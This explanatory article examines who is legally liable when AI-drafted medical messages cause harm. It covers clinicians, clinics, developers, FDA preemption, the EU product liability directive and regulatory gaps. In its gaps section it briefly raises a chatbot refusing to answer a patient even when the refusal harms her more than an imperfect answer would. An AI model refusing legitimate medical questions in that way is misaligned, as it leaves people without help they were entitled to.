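The California lawsuit over Health in ChatGPT asks the court to halt the product until independent auditors have checked it. Such an order would protect users before they are injured, as the FDA's review of a new device is supposed to do. But judges usually want evidence that serious harm is likely, and test results such as the disputed 52% figure for missed emergencies may not be enough. OpenAI can also point to its disclaimer and its newer models.

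### Who pays when a clinician approved the error

Suppose the diabetes nurse approves a draft telling the 52-year-old man that he has diabetes. His blood count, which the nurse could have opened with one click, shows an iron deficiency that could have raised his diabetes test result. He takes metformin for six months before another doctor notices the deficiency. In the United States, he could bring claims against three parties.

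The nurse is the most exposed to liability. A court would ask whether a competent nurse in the same position would have opened the blood count. "The software wrote it" is a poor defence for someone who signed off the message. The nurse could argue that most clinicians would also have missed the error, and the planted-error experiment offers some support for this, but a common lapse can still be negligent.

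The clinic is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work. It may also be at fault itself, for instance if it gave the nurse 20 drafts an hour when a careful review of each takes six minutes. A well-known test from a 1947 US case treats someone as careless for skipping a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance of harm without it and *L* the size of the harm. Suppose that opening the blood count costs the clinic $1 of a nurse's time and prevents a $50,000 injury once in 10,000 drafts. The expected benefit is $5 a draft, so a clinic that leaves no time for it looks careless. In malpractice cases, courts rely more on what competent professionals actually do, so the formula is more relevant to the clinic's staffing than to the nurse's judgement.

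The developer might be liable if the software was defective, for example because it hid the blood count. The developer would probably argue that it supplied a draft to a trained professional who was supposed to check it. US courts accept a similar argument from drug companies, which can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. That defence is much weaker when software writes to the patient directly, so requiring a nurse to sign off can move legal risk from the developer to the nurse. The developer's contract with the clinic may also move risk to the clinic, if the clinic has agreed to cover the developer's losses.

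FDA authorization can also affect a patient's legal claim. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices reach the market by easier routes, which protect their makers much less. A patient harmed by a system that passed the strictest review could therefore find it harder to sue than one harmed by a chatbot the FDA never examined.

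Clinicians may also become liable for rejecting a good draft. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that AI may become part of the standard of care, changing what counts as reasonable practice. If a system warns that a patient needs an urgent potassium test and a doctor deletes the warning, the patient's lawyer will ask why. Physicians' use of AI in NOHARM suggests that such cases may not be rare.

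The log will be important evidence, whether it helps or hurts the clinic. It can show that a doctor opened the blood count and recorded a reason, or that the approval came three seconds after the draft appeared. A clinic that keeps no log avoids creating evidence against itself, but it also has no record to use in defending a careful nurse.

The AMA has proposed a liability framework with clear accountability, to protect patients and support trustworthy innovation. For doctors, the main question in any such framework is how much each party's responsibility should depend on what it controls. The nurse could have opened the blood count, the clinic chose the workload, and only the developer could have put the blood count next to the draft. Making the nurse solely responsible would give the clinic and the developer little reason to improve the system.

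The EU has gone further in making software companies liable. A new directive on product liability covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. When the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume part of it. A company can also be liable for a defect that it introduces in an update, which matters for systems whose models change every few months.

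### What the rules leave out

The woman with a potassium of 5.8 has very different protection depending on where she asks her question. If her Californian clinic's system answers, the clinic has to tell her that AI wrote the reply or have a provider review it, and a medical board can investigate the doctor in charge. If she pastes the same number into a general chatbot, the disclosure rule doesn't apply, there is no licence for a board to suspend, and the FDA has so far done little to regulate such products. She could sue if she were injured, but she would have to prove that the answer caused the injury.

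Lawsuits are also a poor way to find moderate errors. Six months of unnecessary metformin may cause an upset stomach and a few hundred dollars in costs, which is too little for most lawyers to take the case. A system could make that mistake with thousands of patients without the error ever leading to a lawsuit.

Few of these laws deal with delay. California lets a clinic skip the notice if a provider reviews the message, and Illinois requires a professional to approve a treatment plan, but neither rule sets a time by which the patient must hear back. A clinic could comply with both and still leave a worried patient waiting all weekend. These rules also give no claim to a patient whom a chatbot refuses to answer, even if the refusal harms her more than an imperfect answer would have.

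A separate federal rule on discrimination requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AMA. Those efforts could include checking that an emergency message works in Spanish. The rule does not set a limit on how many emergencies a system may miss among Spanish-speaking patients.

The State of Utah told its medical board that there is no regulatory category for software that behaves like a semi-autonomous practitioner, and no standard way to report near misses. For example, if a nurse stops an AI draft telling a patient with a potassium of 6.4 to wait until Monday, the patient is safe, but nobody has to tell a regulator, and another clinic using the same model may get the same draft the next day.
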